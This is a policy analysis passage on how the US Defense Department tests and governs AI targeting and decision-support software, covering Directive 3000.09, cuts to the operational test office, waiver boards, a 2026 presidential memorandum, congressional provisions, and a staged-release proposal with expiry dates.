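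How binding a rule is depends on who can waive or change it. The Pentagon can waive a law only if Congress allows it, but it can rewrite or waive its own directives. Its staff are mostly free to ignore guidance.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The latest public version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* dates from 2023. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, but their software may find, suggest and rank potential targets.

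| System | Realistic testing | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon that attacks targets of its own choosing | Required | Required before development and again before fielding |
| Supervised autonomous defence of a base or ship against incoming missiles | Required | Exempt |
| Weapon whose software suggests targets to an operator | Required | Exempt |
| Software that is not part of a weapon system | Not covered | Not covered |

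In the senior review, three top officials must confirm that tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy countermeasures, and that developers can quickly correct faulty behaviour. They also check that someone will watch for changes in the system's data inputs and use that could cause failures. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate testing rules.

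Target-suggesting software inside a Patriot battery would fall under the directive's testing rules. The Maven Smart System serves many units and is not part of any one weapon, so it probably falls outside the directive entirely. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring Maven under the testing rules, but it would still not need senior review as long as an operator selected each target. If the senior review's rule on data inputs had applied to Maven, the Pentagon would have had a formal reason to ask who was checking for outdated target records.

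The directive is also aimed at preventing a different kind of mistake, "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The Minab strike does not fit this definition well, because staff were wrong about what the building was, but the missile apparently hit the building they had chosen.

In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. No updated text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or changed the directive's scope.

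### Optional guidance, and the British approach

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI covers decision-support systems, but programs don't have to follow it. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes the Pentagon's test guidance as "generally not binding and therefore optional to follow". A program manager can make parts of the guidebook binding on a company by writing them into its contract.

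Directive 3000.09 is binding, but it sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of test cases. It requires "rigorous" testing that gives "sufficient confidence", so one program could test a detector on 50 buildings and another on 5,000, and both could argue that they had complied.

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, is broader. It covers AI across the ministry, including software that only advises, and its directive part is mandatory. It doesn't set a universal pass mark either, because acceptable risk depends on the use.

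Britain is also bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises counts as a means or method of warfare. Even where a state reviews such software, the lawyers need error rates from testers to judge whether its use would endanger civilians unlawfully.

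### The 2025 cuts to the test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing across the US armed forces. By law, major weapons programs need its approval for their operational test plans. It can also choose to oversee other programs, possibly including decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law did not require or that duplicated others' work. His memo left it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

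Testing is still required after the cuts, and the army, navy and air force still have their own test organisations. But a service that wants a system quickly now faces fewer outside reviewers. An office restricted to its legal duties would also probably give up voluntary oversight of software such as Maven before other work.

GAO's audit, published that December, partly supports critics of the old system. The Pentagon expected major programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, up from 10 years in 2019. Policies for the programs that account for most weapons spending largely did not require early involvement of testers, repeated testing or continuous user feedback. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven.

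Programs often blame delays on problems found in tests, when the real cause is an unrealistic plan that assumed the tests would go well. GAO did not conclude that testing caused most of the delay, and it compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine". If GAO is right, cutting tests would often save less time than managers expect, because engineers would still have to fix the faults later.

In November 2025 Hegseth ordered a wider overhaul of weapons buying that included less test oversight and simpler test requirements. GAO had already sent the Pentagon its draft report and did not assess whether these changes would address the problems it had found.

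### A board to remove barriers

Hegseth went further in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, writing that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the Pentagon now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

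The strategy created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is not a law, so the board could in principle waive its testing rules, unless the board's authority has unpublished limits. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board, and the same office oversees developmental testing, so it sets testing standards and can also excuse programs from them. No public list of the board's waivers appears to exist.

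Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He named seven priority projects, including Agent Network, each with a single accountable leader. The Pentagon would judge AI projects by how fast they were deployed, how much people used them and what effect they had on missions, and would base future funding mainly on the last two.

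"Mission effect" could include errors, but the strategy does not mention an error rate. Usage is a poor substitute for one, because a tool would score well on usage if staff accepted its recommendations without checking them.

Project leaders had six months to give their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the Pentagon missed that deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status by mid-August. They think the Pentagon was right to clear away old barriers but has not built up the staff and facilities to test what it now adopts. In May it increased the number of AI companies approved for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

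### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

President Trump's order to update Directive 3000.09 came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum asks for faster adoption of AI and also for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". Several of its provisions could help testers:

- The defense secretary, through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.
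- A plan for computing facilities should include a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.
- Companies may not materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

The last provision would let testers know when a model has changed and needs a new test.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance (establishing that AI is reliable and controllable) and provides no money for it. This is slightly too harsh because the memorandum names officials to write the test methods, though it names no one to run the tests or stop a system that fails them.

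It also revoked the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the accompanying guidance, which had required realistic testing of "high-impact" AI. That category could have included some targeting software. Officials had until 3 September to write a replacement policy, which could restore a similar requirement if it closely followed the civilian rules.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger of rewriting Directive 3000.09 quickly. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

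The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. By that definition, targeting software is controllable only if someone finds out what the strikes hit. The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff did that work before the cuts.

### What Congress has added

Congress can make testing rules that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive, usually through the annual defense authorization act. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to form a team to assess its AI models and to write a common framework for doing so by June 2027. It also required the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. That directive does not cover most decision-support software, so the Pentagon can field such software without a waiver and therefore without notifying Congress under this requirement.

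In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more detailed draft for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing weapons review into law, set criteria for testing, and require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. DOT&E would have to make sure that the systems worked in realistic conditions. This would be a large new duty for the office, which faces a two-thirds budget cut.

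The repository could preserve warnings like those about Patriot and the 737 MAX, provided someone had to respond to them, but it would not capture late errors that nobody notices.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, and the negotiated version may differ from the committee's draft. The bill's research and testing title has sections on deputy directors for DOT&E, regional test centres and an alternative test pathway for selected programs. No section heading in that title mentions an incident repository or a review of autonomous weapons, though Congress could put these elsewhere in the act.

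### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding can point to errors made under the process they want to replace. Coalition staff bombed the Razzo house in Mosul without Maven, and the false record of the Minab school survived for years under the older rules. If software would prevent even a third of such mistakes, each month spent testing it leads to avoidable deaths. Troops can also die while they wait for a tool that would have found the enemy first. A fair test therefore compares software with staff as they work now, as the MASAI trial compared AI-supported screening with double reading. Requiring the software to be nearly perfect would leave a worse process in place.

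Models also become outdated faster than traditional test cycles can be completed. Kane and Chaudhry, who want more testing, cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, but developers have since replaced those models. A military test report that takes a year to write would also describe outdated models.

Finally, some conditions exist only in war, as Maven's developers found in Ukraine.

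### The case for testing first

Hegseth's strategy promises feedback from operators "within days not years". Operators can report within days that a map loads slowly, but not that a house was wrongly listed as a weapons store. A developer who relies on their feedback will fix the visible faults but not the errors that surface later, so the software will seem to improve steadily.

A force could reasonably test less before fielding if it inspected more afterwards, but the Pentagon has cut both its test office and its civilian-harm staff.

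Early use can also make later testing harder. Hospitals could not hide the Epic sepsis alerts for a fair comparison once staff depended on them. A command that has reorganised around 20 people and a targeting platform would have the same difficulty, and may no longer have enough analysts to do the work without the platform.

Kane and Chaudhry add that testing can speed up adoption. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and find ways to avoid using it.

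### How quickly someone would notice a fault

Both arguments can be right, depending on how long a fault stays hidden. Suppose staff approve 1,000 targets a month, and 100 of them are wrong. New software has an 80 percent chance of cutting the wrong approvals to 70 a month, and a 20 percent chance of containing a fault that raises them to 160. The force plans to use the software for two years. A two-month test would reliably reveal the fault, and if anyone finds it, staff go back to the old process.

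| What the force does | Wrong targets avoided in two years, on average |
|---|---|
| Fields at once, and nobody ever finds a fault | 288 |
| Fields at once, and finds any fault after a year | 432 |
| Fields at once, and finds any fault after four months | 528 |
| Tests for two months, then fields only sound software | 528 |
| Fields at once, and finds any fault after one month | 564 |

Sound software avoids 30 wrong targets a month, and faulty software adds 60. Immediate fielding avoids an average of 12 a month (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 60) for as long as any fault stays hidden. Testing first avoids an average of 24 a month (0.8 × 30), but only for the remaining 22 months. In this example, immediate fielding is better if someone will find any fault within four months. The coalition took 15 months to confirm the Razzo strike, even though there were survivors and a published video.

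The software's useful life also matters. If a newer model will replace it after three months, fielding it immediately avoids 36 wrong targets, while testing it for two months first avoids only 24. But a one-week test would avoid about 66. The short life of models is therefore a much better reason to shorten tests than to skip them.

Much of the work in a good test is collecting cases with known answers, which testers can reuse. Running a new model on 3,000 stored cases might take a night. In a trial with staff, 40 analysts would each need about 17 hours to assess 50 buildings at 20 minutes per building. Both tests would fit within Hegseth's 30 days if the archive of cases already existed and stayed hidden from the companies.

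The Pentagon could collect most of the facts needed to choose between the two approaches. It would need to know how often staff make errors on the same cases with and without the software, and how long it usually takes to discover a wrong strike. It should also record how many days each waiver saved and what went wrong afterwards. If waiving a test usually saved two weeks in a program that was three years late for other reasons, the case for waivers would be weak. The case for early fielding would be much stronger if random inspections of strike sites reliably exposed new faults within a month.

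### Staged release with expiry dates

Releasing software in stages could give troops some of its benefits early while limiting the harm from a hidden fault. A targeting tool might start with a silent trial, then suggest leads that analysts investigate from scratch, and only later feed target lists directly. At each stage, approval would expire on a set date unless a named official renewed it.

Hegseth's priority projects already have single accountable leaders, and Directive 3000.09 already requires a new senior review when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The Pentagon could apply the same list to decision-support software and add a large increase in workload as another trigger. Maven had been in use for years before the war with Iran, so testing only new products would have missed it. The workload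 trigger could have prompted a new test before staff used Maven to help prepare 1,000 strikes in a day.

If the model were updated monthly, no version would last long enough to pass through every stage. Testers could let an update keep its predecessor's approval if the two gave nearly the same answers on the stored cases. If the versions disagreed on 60 of 3,000 cases, testers would examine those 60 first. They would still need to measure the overall error rate, because both versions could give the same wrong answer.

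An approval might also expire in the middle of a battle. Shutting the software off could be more dangerous than leaving it on, so it should drop back to the previous stage, with an analyst independently checking each target. At the Iran campaign's average rate of about 340 targets a day, spending half an hour on each would take about 15 analysts working 12-hour shifts. At the 5,000 a day that Maven can reportedly process, it would take more than 200. A command without 200 spare analysts would have to strike fewer targets until the tests were done, and it should know that before the war starts.

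Before the named owner can renew, someone outside the project, such as a DOT&E official, should have to agree that the evidence is sufficient. Project leaders whose superiors rank them by speed have an incentive to renew, much as Boeing's employees had reasons not to reopen the question of pilots who react slowly. The Barrier Removal Board could still waive the expiry date unless Congress put it into law.

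Expiry dates would do little about late errors if officials could renew an approval just because nobody had complained. Renewal should require new evidence, such as inspections of 100 recommendations chosen at random from those made since the last approval. A command that had not paid for inspections would then lose approval for the later stages, which would give it a reason to rebuild the inspection staff. In countries where inspectors cannot go, the later stages would have to be limited to targets that other sensors can confirm. Houses would stay at the stage where analysts investigate every lead themselves.
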